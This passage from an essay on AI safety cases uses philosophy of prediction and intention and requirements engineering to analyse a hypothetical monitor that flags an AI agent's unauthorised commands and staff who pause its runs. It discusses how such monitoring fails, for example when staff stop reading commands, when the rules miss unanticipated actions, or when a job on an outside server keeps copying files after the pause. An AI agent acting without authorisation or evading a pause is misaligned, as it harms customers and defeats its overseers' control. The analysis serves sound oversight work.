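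Lucas makes a similar point about a tax credit for companies that invest in equipment. Earlier estimates had treated any credit as permanent. He calculated the effect of switching on a credit that companies know is off for five years on average and then on for one. With plausible costs of capital and depreciation, the credit increased the amount of equipment companies wanted to own by about four and a half times as much as the standard method implied, because companies buy while the credit lasts. Lucas thought a more realistic model would give a somewhat smaller ratio. Even so, any prediction of the credit's effect has to specify how long companies expect it to last.

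From such cases Lucas concluded that economists can evaluate only policies that follow a rule people understand, and that governments that want to forecast how citizens will respond must tell them what they plan to do. Lucas showed that a policy can change the relations behind a forecast, but the size of the change has to be determined from evidence. Keynesian economists questioned whether such changes explained why unemployment and inflation both rose in the 1970s.

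A safeguard can have the same problem. Suppose engineers who read an agent's commands catch half of the unauthorised ones, and a monitor catches 90% in tests. If their mistakes are independent, the two together should miss 5%. But engineers who know a monitor is running may stop reading the commands, and then the company misses 10%, twice the forecast, even though both measurements were correct when the company made them.

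### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Even a measure that has passed a good trial may fail somewhere else. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie set out what a policymaker has to establish before relying on such a trial. Cartwright, in *Evidence*, reprints the chapter that contains their argument, which has three premises:

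1. The policy played a positive causal role there.
2. It can play the same causal role here.
3. The support factors it needs are present here, for at least some people.

The conclusion is that the policy will work here, in the weak sense that it will improve the outcome for at least some people. It may still harm others, or do more harm than good overall. A support factor is a condition that must be present for a measure to have its effect. *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy* (Cartwright and Stegenga, 2011) gives the example of a magnet, which lifts a pin but not a matchstick because the object must be made of iron or a similar metal.

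A comparison like the one between users and non-users of the safety measure does not establish that the policy worked there. A well-run randomised trial avoids this problem, but its result is still an average. Cartwright and Hardie mention an antidepressant that helped teenagers on average but seemed to make some of them suicidal. An average effect of zero can likewise hide large benefits for some people and large harms for others, so a disappointing trial does not prove that a policy can never help.

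A nutrition programme in Bangladesh illustrates how the premise about causal roles can fail. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, infants became healthier after a programme taught their mothers about nutrition. Officials in Bangladesh copied the programme, but later evaluations found that it had little effect on infant health there. Cartwright and Hardie explain that the mother-in-law, rather than the mother, controlled the food in the Bangladeshi families, so teaching the mother could not improve the children's diet, however well it was done.

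If the programme had taught the mothers-in-law instead, it could still have failed for lack of a support factor. A mother-in-law who knows what a baby should eat cannot provide it if the family does not have enough food. California's attempt to improve reading by cutting class sizes also failed for lack of support factors. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie, 2012) explains that the policy had worked in Tennessee but needed enough adequate teachers and classroom space, and that California was short of both. Hardie also discusses security cameras, which need enough police nearby to make an arrest likely. A monitor that watches an AI agent similarly needs someone who can respond to its flags.

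Cartwright and Hardie express the role of support factors in an equation. Simplified slightly, it is:

```
outcome = a1 + a2 × starting level + a3 × b × x + a4 × z
```

Here x is the policy, b represents its support factors and z represents causes that work separately from it. If b is zero, the policy contributes nothing, however large a3 is. In an ideal trial, the measured effect of introducing the policy is a3 times the *average* of b among the participants. Suppose a monitor reduces the risk of harm in a run by 5 percentage points when someone is on duty to respond, and by nothing otherwise. A company with someone on duty for 90% of its runs would measure a reduction of 4.5 points. Another company with the same monitor but someone on duty for 30% of its runs would measure a reduction of only 1.5 points.

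Researchers often say that a result will carry over to places that are sufficiently similar. Cartwright and Hardie object that this advice is vague and, if taken seriously, too demanding. They quote a team that evaluated Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment. The team limited its results to families like those in the study, who lived in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s and were organised enough to complete an application. Cartwright and Hardie complain that the team doesn't explain why it lists these features but not the location of the cities. Similarity can also be the wrong aim. If the company with someone on duty for 30% of its runs increases that share, it has no reason to stop at 90% just because the trial did.

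Weinberger (2014), in *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of the book, argues that whether the programme in Bangladesh lacked a causal role or a support factor depends on how the analyst describes it. An analyst could write one equation for both places, with a term for teaching mothers and another for teaching mothers-in-law. "Teach the mother" would then appear in the equation for Bangladesh too, and the programme would have failed there only because its support factors were missing. Weinberger suggests that the causal role premise is about finding the best description. "Teach whoever controls the food" applies in both places, unlike "teach the mother". But "teach whoever looks after the child" is just as general and might lead officials to the wrong person, and Weinberger finds little guidance in the book on how to choose between such descriptions.

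The pause raises the same difficulty. "Pausing the run prevents harm" may be true on a test system and false for an agent that has started a job on an outside server. "Cutting off everything the agent can act through prevents harm" is more likely to be true in both cases. An author who uses the more general description also has a better idea of what to check in a new setting, namely everything the agent can reach.

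Policymakers also have to consider how people will carry out the policy. Cartwright and Stegenga imagine someone who hires an industrial magnet to lift a car and throws the magnet's heavy packing case into the boot. The magnet could have lifted the car without the case, but it can't lift both. Doubts about the premises also add up. A reviewer who is 80% sure of each of Cartwright and Hardie's three premises, and treats them as independent, can be only about 51% sure that all three are true.

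### A prediction that needs causal evidence

Claim C5 in the monitor example, "if staff pause the run in time, harm is avoided", is purely a prediction. But it is a prediction about the effect of pausing, and a record of what happened after past pauses may be a poor guide to that effect.

Suppose a monitor raises 200 flags, 100 serious and 100 trivial. A serious flag leads to harm 50% of the time if nobody pauses the run and 20% of the time if someone does. Trivial flags never lead to harm. Staff pause the run after 90 of the serious flags and 10 of the trivial ones. Harm then follows 18 of the 100 flags that led to a pause, but only 5 of the 100 that didn't. An analyst who compares these figures would conclude that pausing makes harm more likely. Adjusting for how serious the flags are reverses the result, since harm would follow 10% of flags if staff always paused and 25% if they never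 did.

If developers and their practices stay the same, the observed incident rate of 3.6% is a sound forecast for deployments that use the safety measure. But a safety case author who writes "the measure will keep the incident rate at 3.6%" is claiming that the measure causes that rate. To support this claim, the author needs a trial, or an argument that nothing else explains the difference, and must also show that the measure's support factors are present in the new setting. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* makes the general point that ecologists need either experimental evidence or a causal analysis to predict what an intervention will do.

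### A conditional prediction plus a wish

If a claim about a safeguard can be a pure prediction, someone may object that plans are just predictions that people care about. On this view, a company that plans to pause the run after a flag only predicts that pausing will prevent harm and wants to prevent it. This view is partly right, because a plan is unlikely to succeed if the prediction behind it is false. As Cartwright and Stegenga put it, people who adopt a policy are betting on a causal model, whether they have thought about it or not.

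The reduction leaves out the choice of means. As with the standing order to pause, managers who accept the prediction and share the goal may still prefer to withdraw the agent's passwords.

The reduction also requires people to make the prediction before adding the plan, which they cannot always do. In Lucas's tax credit example, economists could not predict the credit's effect until they knew how long companies expected it to last, which depends partly on what the government intends. Engineers may likewise react differently to a one-week trial of automatic pauses than to a permanent rule. In such cases, the "if" part of the prediction has to describe the plan.

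People can predict that an action will help, and want that result, without deciding to act. A smoker may believe that quitting would improve his health, and want better health, without planning to quit. Everyone at a company may agree that pausing a run prevents harm, and want to prevent it, while each assumes that someone else will pause the run. C4, the claim that staff will pause the run, is then false even though C5 is true.

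An outside auditor can also predict that staff *will* pause the run, and hope that they do, but the combined predictions are still not a plan, because the staff decide whether to pause.

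## Plans and predictions about one's own actions

An engineer on duty who says "I will pause the run" will decide herself whether to pause it, unlike an outside auditor. She may be announcing a decision or estimating from experience how she will behave. Philosophers disagree about whether she can do both at once, and so about whether people can judge how likely they are to carry out a plan while they are making it.

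### Being sick and taking a walk

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe contrasts "I am going to be sick" with "I am going to take a walk". The first is normally a prediction and the second normally an expression of intention, though both have the same grammatical form. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* adds that people can use a single sentence either way. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be predicting failure because he has done no work, or may intend to fail by handing in a blank paper.

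Predictions and statements of intention need different support. If a speaker says she is going to be sick and a friend asks why, she gives evidence, such as the oysters she had for lunch. If she says she is going to take a walk and the friend asks why, she gives a reason for walking, such as wanting some air. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* uses this difference as a test. If the question "Why?", meaning "What is your reason for doing it?", applies to what a speaker says about her own future action, she is expressing an intention and not just predicting.

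*Emocions, intencions i les seves expressions* explains that Anscombe takes "I am going to take a walk" to describe a future event, the walk, and not only the speaker's state of mind. If the speaker stays at home, what she said has turned out false, even if she was sincere. Similarly, a company that writes "we will pause the run" and then doesn't cannot defend the sentence by showing that it intended to pause.

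According to *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a person can form a view of her own future by deciding, based on her reasons for acting, or by predicting, based on evidence of what is likely. In the paper's example, scientists implant a chip that controls a student's thoughts and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She can predict that she will walk, but she has not decided to. So a statement about one's own future action does not always express an intention. An engineer who says "I'll pause it, I always do" may only be reporting her track record.

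### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe's best-known example is a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. By the end of the trip the two lists may be identical. But if the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the notes, and changing the word corrects it.

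Philosophers later called this difference direction of fit. When a statement and the world do not match, the direction of fit determines which of them someone should change. Someone whose prediction is false should change the prediction, while someone who has not done what she planned should change what she does, if she still can. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) uses "world-to-mind" for beliefs and "mind-to-world" for intentions, but other philosophers use them the other way round, so it is safer to say whether the statement or the action needs correcting.

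Not every gap between a list and a shopping bag is the shopper's fault. Anscombe imagines going out in Oxford with "tackle for catching sharks" on her list. If she comes back without it, the mistake was in writing the list. The shopper may also simply change his mind. All of these cases have counterparts in the example of the monitor and the pause:

| In the shop | On the run | What needs correcting |
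|---|---|---|
| The shopper buys margarine by mistake | The engineer overlooks a flag | What the engineer does |
| The list includes shark tackle | The rule allows one minute for a pause that takes ten | The rule, or the pause control |
| The shopper changes his mind | Managers withdraw the rule | The safety case, if it still relies on the rule |
| The detective writes down the wrong item | The safety case overstates how often staff respond | The safety case |

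Frost (2012) notes that philosophers usually explain Anscombe's contrast between mistakes in performance and mistakes in judgment by direction of fit, and he develops the contrast into a theory of intentional action. The shark tackle example matters for safety cases because it shows that a plan can also contain a mistake in judgment. A manager who disciplines the engineer for failing to meet the one-minute rule has treated a mistake in the plan as a mistake in performance.

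### Whether an intention includes a belief

Many philosophers think that anyone who intends to do something also believes that they will do it. If they are right, direction of fit does not completely separate plans from predictions.

The British philosopher Paul Grice argued for this belief condition in *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971). In his example, a man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may not be there, because the police want to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. His listener can fairly complain that he should have said he *hoped* to go, or that he intended to go if he was free. In Grice's view, someone who says flatly that he intends to do something implies that he will do it.

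David Velleman goes further in *Practical Reflection* (1989), where he treats an intention as a kind of belief about what one will do. On his account, this belief tends to be self-fulfilling, because people want their behaviour to make sense to them and so tend to do what they expect to do. The belief also helps explain why deciding is useful. A woman who has decided to spend Friday in Chicago can book a hotel there because she can now assume she will need one.

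Donald Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once, doubting that the bottom copies will be legible. If all ten come out, he has made ten copies intentionally, so it seems that he intended to make them without believing that he would. A defender of the belief condition can reply that the man intended only to press as hard as he could, and was merely trying for ten copies. This reply preserves the condition, but it implies that people do not intend many of the results they work hardest for.

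The man with the carbon paper doubts whether his action will succeed, but people can also doubt whether they will act at all. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), describes someone who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows that, once on his bicycle, he tends to ride on without thinking. Likewise, the engineer on duty may doubt that pausing the run will prevent harm (claim C5) or that she will respond to the flag in time (C4).

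Bratman does not think a person who intends to do something must believe that she will do it. He describes plans as commitments that settle a matter, so that people with limited time to think need not keep reopening it. Suppose a manager decides on Monday that an engineer will be on duty during every run. On Tuesday she no longer asks whether to staff the night shift, only who should work it. On Wednesday she turns down a request to send all the trained engineers on a course, because that would leave nobody to respond to flags. Her plan guides these decisions even if she isn't sure it will work.

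Bratman still requires a rational planner to settle on the necessary means in time and to keep her plans consistent with each other and with her beliefs. The manager can plan to have flags answered while thinking that staff may miss some of them, but she cannot rationally keep that plan if she is convinced that nobody will be on duty.

If Grice and Velleman are right, a reviewer who knows that the manager sincerely intends a result also knows that the manager predicts it. If Davidson and Bratman are right, the reviewer has to ask her separately how confident she is. On both views, the reviewer learns only what the manager believes, and she may be wrong. The self-fulfilling beliefs that Velleman describes help little here, because they concern the believer's own actions, and the manager's plan depends on other people's.

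### The argument of Levi and Spohn

The belief condition concerns people who have already formed an intention, but decision theorists have a similar dispute about people who are still choosing. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that someone deciding between options cannot sensibly assign probabilities to them. Isaac Levi (2007) defends much the same view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, and the view is usually known by that title.

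Levi separates a weak thesis from a strong one. According to the weak thesis, a person who is choosing must treat every option as a serious possibility, so she cannot be certain which one she will take. According to the strong thesis, she should not assign her options any probabilities at all, not even 70% and 30%. Both apply only while she is deliberating. Suppose the monitor has raised a flag and the engineer on duty is deciding whether to pause the run. Levi's argument for the strong thesis then goes roughly as follows:

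1. Principles of rational choice must sometimes rule out an option that is open to the engineer, or they would give her no guidance.
2. An option is open to her only if she is not already certain that she won't take it.
3. If she has probabilities for her options, and uses them to make decisions, they match the rates at which she would bet on what she will do.
4. A rational person would bet on taking one of her best options at a rate that means certainty.
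5. So if the engineer has such probabilities, she is certain that she won't take an inferior option.
6. Inferior options are therefore not open to her, and the principles have nothing to rule out.
7. This contradicts the first premise, so she should not have such probabilities.

The premise about betting on one's best option needs an argument of its own. Suppose the engineer values pausing at 10 and letting the run continue at 4. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 5 if she pauses. She decides about the ticket and the run together, which gives her four options. If the ticket costs 5, their values are:

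| | Pause the run | Let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | 10 + 5 − 5 = 10 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Don't buy it | 10 | 4 |

If the ticket costs less than 5, her best option is to buy it and pause. If it costs more, she does better to pause without it. The most she should pay is therefore 5, for a ticket that pays 5. Someone who pays the full prize for a ticket is betting as if she were certain to win. This limit would be the same if she valued continuing at 9.9, so the certainty does not reflect how strongly she prefers to pause.

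Spohn's own betting argument is slightly different. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, illustrates it with someone who prefers B to A, but would do A for a net gain of more than 4. A ticket on A that costs 10 and pays 15 gives a gain of 5, so he buys it and does A. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 gives a gain of only 2, so he refuses it. Both tickets offer the same odds, so someone betting on a horse race who liked one should like the other. But this person can make the ticket win himself, so he needs to consider only the gain. He therefore has no betting rate for A from which anyone could infer a probability.

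Spohn also has a simpler argument that doesn't depend on bets. A person chooses the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may", so the probabilities of her own acts don't affect her decision. Levi accepts this argument. He claims only that such probabilities would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", not that having them is self-contradictory.

### Replies to the argument

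Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options, but denies that she therefore has no probabilities. The problem with betting is that a bet on her own choice gives her a new motive. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives an example of the same problem that involves no choice. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if a bet paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it. The bet would change his confidence, but that doesn't show that he had none before. The example is a good reason to reject the premise that probabilities match betting rates, because it shows that bets can be poor measures of confidence even for events that nobody is deliberating about.

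Rabinowicz also objects to treating the bet and the action as a package. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he might not accelerate if he had any doubt that he would change lanes. Similarly, the engineer may be willing to buy the ticket and pause without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. Levi replies that, in his example, she controls the whole package, so she has no room for doubt. But then the price she would pay for the package reflects her preferences rather than how likely she thinks she is to pause.

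Rabinowicz suggests a bet that would not distort the engineer's motives. She agrees to trade a ticket at a stated price without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. She would gain by pausing if she were the buyer and by not pausing if she were the seller, so while she has no idea which she will be, the agreement gives her no reason to favour either action. Suppose the ticket pays 100 if she pauses, and she thinks it 70% likely that she will. At a price of 60 she might have to sell a ticket worth 70 to her, and at a price of 80 she might have to buy it. If she wants to avoid an expected loss in either case, she will agree only to a price of 70, which matches her probability. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely that uncertain about which side of a bet they will be on.

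Hájek disputes several other steps. Rational people need not be certain that they will choose rationally, since they know they sometimes make mistakes. Even someone who is certain she will choose the best option may have to deliberate to find out which option that is, and until she does, the inferior ones remain serious possibilities for her. He also points out that "open" is ambiguous. It can mean that a person is able to take the option, and certainty does not close an option in this sense, since a diner who is certain that he will order the red wine can still order the white. It can also mean that the person's beliefs leave undecided whether he will take the option. Even when only one option is still open in this sense, principles of choice can be useful, because he can use them to check his decision.

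Rabinowicz rejects Spohn's claim that these probabilities have no use, replying that they help people decide what to think about. Someone who is very unlikely to take an option that looks unattractive need not spend long considering it. Even useless beliefs may be harmless, so it is unclear why people should give them up when they start to deliberate. If the engineer estimated in the morning that she would pause after 70% of flags, the arrival of a flag does not show that her evidence was bad.

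James Joyce replies, in an argument Liu and Price set out at length, that beliefs about one's own decisions are special because they can make themselves true. As the engineer comes to see that pausing is the better option, she becomes more confident that she will decide to pause. Her growing confidence helps bring the decision about and so provides its own evidence, whereas the same reasoning about the weather would be wishful thinking. Joyce agrees with Levi's side that "I am likely to do it, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning. He also holds that someone deliberating may legitimately ignore evidence about what she is likely to do.

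Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and his opponents disagree mostly about words. They compare Joyce with the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who would have said that the engineer is forming an intention and can have a belief about pausing only once she has formed it. Joyce counts part of the intention as a belief from the start. These two positions are close, but this does less to reconcile Levi with Hájek, who thinks that an agent's past choices are evidence for her as much as for anyone else.

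Vavova grants that Hájek defeats the arguments he considers, but thinks he misses the most plausible version of the thesis, which is that a person who is deliberating should not *take into account* evidence about what she is likely to do. This version fits the engineer better than a ban on having probabilities about her own actions. The engineer may know that she has ignored three of her last ten flags, but it would be a mistake to treat this as a reason to ignore the next one.

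*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues against a complete ban on using predictions about one's own actions when deciding what to do, because imperfect people have a responsibility to manage their own failings. An engineer who expects to sleep through an alert should set a louder alarm, not conclude that she has no duty to respond. But the paper also holds that the standards for how she would ideally behave keep some weight even when she expects to fall short of them.

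### Promising against the evidence

Berislav Marušić's *Promising against the Evidence* (2013) discusses the related problem of people promising to do difficult things, such as giving up smoking, despite evidence that they may well fail. Suppose the engineer has responded in time to 8 of her last 20 night-time alerts, and promises a colleague, "I'll pause the run if anything comes up tonight." If she goes by her record and expects to fail, her promise seems insincere, but if she believes she will succeed, her belief seems irrational.

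She could avoid the problem by promising only to try, but that may be of little use to her colleague, who wants to know whether somebody will pause the run. She could also say that a sincere promise requires only a firm intention, not a belief that she will keep it. Bratman's account of plans allows this unless she is convinced that she will fail.

Marušić makes the bolder claim that someone who can choose whether to pause the run can settle whether she will by deciding, and that her reasons for pausing can justify her in believing that she will. If she instead predicts her conduct from statistics, she avoids a decision that is hers to make. The evidence still matters on this view, because it shows her how difficult it is to pause and what she must do to prepare.

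This answer is most convincing for the part of the action that is up to her. She can decide to pause the run once she is awake and looking at the alert, but not while she is asleep. If the alarm wakes her only half the time, her resolve that evening can't raise her chance of responding above 50%. If she buys a better alarm, the evidence about the old one no longer applies, so she is not believing against the evidence. And if she had been equally determined before the 12 alerts she missed, the record would already show what her determination achieves.

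Unless he stays at work, the colleague who relies on her promise cannot decide, as she can, whether the run is paused, so her reasons for pausing it help him only by making it more likely that she will. The promise gives him some evidence that she will, since people often keep their promises, but it also gives him a claim on her. If she fails, he can complain that she let him down, whereas an onlooker who had only predicted that she would respond could say only that his forecast was wrong.

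Marušić thinks that trusting someone involves more than treating her promise as evidence. His 2024 paper, summarised in PhilArchive's *Citations of Deliberation welcomes prediction*, begins with Anscombe's remark that not being believed is an insult and may be an injury. He argues that believing a person requires a distinctive kind of reasoning between people, based on recognition. If a smoker says "I'll give up smoking" and a friend replies with the average success rate, the friend may well have missed what the smoker wanted from him.

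That is reasonable to say about friends, who mostly bear the consequences of their own trust. But the colleague is relying on the engineer's promise partly on behalf of customers who haven't agreed to trust her and whose files the agent could delete. He can accept her promise and hold her to it, but he should also arrange for someone else to be on call.

### When the planner and the forecaster are different people

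In an example of Anscombe's, a doctor tells a patient, in front of a nurse, "Nurse will take you to the operating theatre." The doctor is expressing an intention, giving the nurse an order and telling the patient what will happen. An executive who announces that "staff will pause any run that the monitor flags" can be doing all three, as can a company that publishes such a commitment. The patient can rely on the doctor's sentence because nurses usually do what doctors tell them. Anyone who relies on the executive's sentence likewise needs the staff to follow orders, which they may have to do in the middle of the night.

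| Speaker | What the speaker is doing | Support | If staff ignore a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive: "Staff will pause the run" | Announcing a plan and giving an order | Reasons for pausing | Change what staff do |
| Engineer: "I will pause the run" | Expressing an intention, often a promise | Her reasons for pausing | Answer for the failure and do better |
| Safety case author: "Staff will pause the run" | Making a forecast | Evidence about the staff | Change the forecast |

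The executive's reasons for requiring a pause, however good, are not evidence for C4, the claim that staff will pause the run in time. When an author copies the executive's sentence into the safety case, it needs a different kind of support, even though the wording is the same.

The author cannot use the argument of Levi and Spohn to avoid giving a probability for C4, as the betting example shows. Suppose someone offers the author a ticket that pays 100 if the engineer on duty pauses the run after the next flag. The author can buy or refuse the ticket, but cannot combine buying it with pausing the run, because pausing is not one of the author's options. If the author thinks the engineer is 90% likely to pause, the ticket is worth 90, however much the author wants the engineer to pause.

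The odds matter again, because a ticket that costs 95 and pays 100 is a bad buy for the author, and so is one that costs 950 and pays 1,000, even though its possible gain is ten times as large. Spohn's objection that the probability has no use also fails, because the author needs it to work out how far the pause reduces the overall risk. Levi would agree, since he says that someone who does not control which act will occur can assign probabilities to the possible acts, and that her preferences are irrelevant to how she bets unless she is guilty of wishful thinking.

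Having two people is enough to escape the argument, but one person can escape it too. Levi allows people to predict their own later choices as they would predict someone else's. Ramsey, whom Liu and Price quote, thought that someone could ask about his own future conduct, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", by treating his future self as a separate person. An executive who signs a safety case in March can therefore estimate how often she will approve a pause in June. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn seems to have considered extending the ban to future actions, but many philosophers would find that hard to accept because it would stop people from forecasting their own behaviour. Levi's version of the ban applies only during the minutes when someone is deciding about a particular flag, and nobody writes a safety case during those minutes.

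The argument has more force when the author can still influence what the staff do. Rabinowicz points out that if people cannot assign probabilities to their options, they also cannot assign them to events whose probability depends on which option they choose. Suppose the author is deciding whether to insist on a second engineer for the night shift. The chance of a pause depends on that decision, so on Levi's view the author should not assign it an overall probability yet. The strong thesis still allows conditional probabilities, so the author can say that staff will pause the run after 90% of flags with one engineer on duty and after 97% with two. The author needs these figures to make the choice, and once the company has settled the staffing, the safety case can use the one that applies.

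A company may also write "we will pause the run" as if it were a single agent. Hájek notes that people often attribute beliefs, probabilities and decisions to groups, and he finds it especially implausible that a group could not assign probabilities to its own options. In a company, one person can make a decision while others predict it. Liu and Price imagine a person who carries a digital assistant that predicts his choices from his past behaviour. Together the person and the assistant have probabilities for his actions, even if he has none of his own while he is choosing. A safety team that keeps records of how staff respond can predict an executive's choices in the same way. This fails if the executive can tell the team to write 100% because the company has already decided.

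A prediction about other people can still change what they do. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a man who sees a prediction of what he will do and sets out to falsify it. If he always does the opposite of what he reads, no prediction shown to him can be right, although someone who hides their predictions from him may be right every time. Engineers on duty are not trying to prove the author of a safety case wrong, but they may respond faster after reading that the author expects them to miss one flag in ten, or relax after reading that a colleague will probably catch what they miss. The author should therefore forecast how staff will behave once they know what the safety case says about them.

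When staff miss flags, the executive and the author should respond differently. Suppose the forecast in a safety case is that staff will pause in time after 90% of flags, but they do so after only 70%. The executive should keep the rule and try to improve the response, perhaps by changing the rota or the alarms. The author should lower the forecast to 70% and check whether the system is still safe enough at that rate. If the executive then promises that staff will do better, the author should raise the forecast only after seeing how they respond under the new arrangements.

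## Designing for safety and forecasting safety

When an author copies an executive's order into a safety case, the same words change from a plan into a forecast. Software engineers have a similar problem when they write down what a program is for. The University of Washington's *Optative vs. indicative moods*, which credits the point to the software engineer Michael Jackson, gives the example "Everyone on the escalator is wearing shoes." This may state a fact about the people who use the escalator or a rule that its owner wants them to follow. An engineer who mistakes the rule for a fact will not consider what happens when somebody steps on barefoot.

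In the 1990s, Jackson and the computer scientist Pamela Zave developed a way to keep such statements apart. Zave recalls that they felt they couldn't write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic issues such as control.

### Facts, wishes and specifications

The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* gives definitions from Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. The machine is the computer system that the developers will build, and the environment is the part of the world that matters to the project. An indicative statement describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it, while an optative statement describes the environment as people would like the machine to make it. "Indicative" and "optative" come from grammar, where the optative mood expresses a wish.

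A requirement is an optative statement of what the customer wants. Domain knowledge consists of indicative statements about the environment. A specification is also optative, but it mentions only events and states that the machine shares with the environment, so a programmer can implement it without knowing anything else about the world. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, connects the three in one line:

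```
E, S ⊢ R
```

E stands for what the developers know about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S together, without any other facts about the world. If a reviewer needs another fact to reach R, the developers have left it out of E.

Jackson's example is a lift that should come to a floor when someone presses the button there. The developers know that the car rises when the motor runs upwards, and that it rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. They also know that a sensor at each floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. The controller therefore has to run the motor upwards until the sensor comes on, then switch the motor off. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, so it stops 0.25 inches short.

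Now suppose worn brakes let the car rise 12 inches after the motor switches off, so it stops 3.75 inches above the floor and a passenger trips. The controller did everything in S. The mistake is in E, and testing the software alone would not reveal it.

An indicative statement can be about the future. E describes the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and Jackson notes that a new system can change traffic patterns or people's habits in ways that are very hard to foresee. When an assertion in E later proves false, he attributes this to "a failure of prediction". For example, an assertion that engineers read an agent's commands becomes false if they stop reading them because a monitor is running. People outside the project can also make E false. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many AI applications depend on another company's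 model, which that company may update without notice.

The statements in E are therefore partly forecasts, while R and S describe what people intend to bring about. This distinction resembles direction of fit. If the lift misses the floor because the controller did not meet S, the developers correct the controller, but if the car's stopping distance differs from the one stated in E, they correct E.

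### The monitor and the pause, statement by statement

When the schema is applied to the monitor, the machine is the monitor and the pause control, and the environment is the agent, the staff and any outside servers. The times below are invented.

| | Statement | Mood | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | No unauthorised action by the agent causes harm | Optative | Requirement |
| S1 | The monitor alerts staff within 1 minute of any logged command that matches its rules | Optative | Specification |
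| S2 | The pause control stops the agent within 1 minute of someone pressing it | Optative | Specification |
| X | Staff press the pause control within 10 minutes of an alert | Optative | Expectation |
| E1 | Every unauthorised action begins with a logged command that matches the monitor's rules | Indicative | Domain knowledge |
| E2 | No unauthorised action does harm in its first 12 minutes or after the agent stops | Indicative | Domain knowledge |

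R follows because an unauthorised action begins with a matching command (E1), so staff get an alert by minute 1 (S1), press the control by minute 11 (X) and stop the agent by minute 12 (S2), before any harm (E2). The deduction requires all five statements.

Claim C2 in the safety case, that the monitor flags unauthorised actions, combines S1 with E1. S1 is about a program and its log, while E1 is about everything an agent might do, including actions nobody thought of when writing the rules. If a planted action produces no alert in a test, the engineers have to find out whether S1 failed because the monitor ignored its rules and needs repair, or E1 failed because the rules were inadequate and need changing. Testers who plant only the actions the rules were written for will learn a good deal about S1 but almost nothing about E1.

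The job on an outside server, which keeps copying files after the agent stops, makes E2 false. Jackson describes a similar case in which a customer wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if the passenger gets out early. No controller can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because it cannot detect which passenger pressed which button. The customer would have to change the lift's equipment, which Jackson calls environment engineering. Likewise, if the pause control cannot reach the outside server, improving the control's software will not help, but the company could block the agent's access to such servers.

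Statement X does not fit easily into either half of the schema. It is outside the machine, so the monitor's programmers have to assume it. But it is not a law of nature, so somebody has to make it true. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde calls this an expectation, an assumption that prescribes behaviour the machine cannot enforce. His example is that a driver shall press the accelerator if he or she wants to start. He adds that expectations may require further action, such as writing procedures for people to follow.

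In Jackson's account, people can have both kinds of property. "An engineer woken at night needs four minutes to read an alert" is indicative, and "she presses the control within ten minutes" is optative. If waking and reading took twelve minutes, no order could make X true, and the company would need somebody awake. According to Van Lamsweerde, the practical difference is that people can negotiate or weaken a prescriptive statement but not a descriptive one. Managers can agree to a limit of eight minutes instead of ten, but they cannot make harmful actions take longer by agreeing that they will.

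### Two meanings of "goal"

In van Lamsweerde's branch of requirements engineering, goals are "prescriptive statements of intent", but in Goal Structuring Notation a goal is a claim. An engineer who moves between the two fields can write the same words in a box labelled "goal" to mean either that the team must achieve something or that it has done so.

The meaning of a claim can also change over the life of one diagram. At the start of a project, "the monitor flags unauthorised actions" describes a monitor that nobody has built, but in the finished safety case the same words are a claim that the monitor works. GSN's mark for goals that still need support helps, but it does not show whether the monitor is untested or has not been built.

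Developers may meet a goal that is the wrong one. Van Lamsweerde's main example is a car that releases its own handbrake. The requirement is that the car must release the handbrake when the engine speeds up, since a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator. But he notes that the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts. A driver parked on a hill who switches on the air conditioning could release the handbrake, even though the software met its specification and the car met its requirement. A safety case that reported only whether the developers had met their goals would leave out this danger, which is a reason to keep a claim about the outcome at the top.

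### Evidence from tests and evidence from design

Feakins and colleagues, the safety engineers who criticized the cyberattack template, argue more broadly that the literature on frontier AI safety cases treats a safety case mainly as a justification written after development, when a company is about to release a model. In established safety engineering, a team starts the case at the beginning of development and updates it until the system is retired. The team identifies hazards, changes the design to remove or reduce them, and records why it accepted the remaining risk.

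They use aerospace as a comparison. Aircraft are safe to deploy because of decisions engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers do test aircraft before release, for example to see what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but these tests are one step among many.

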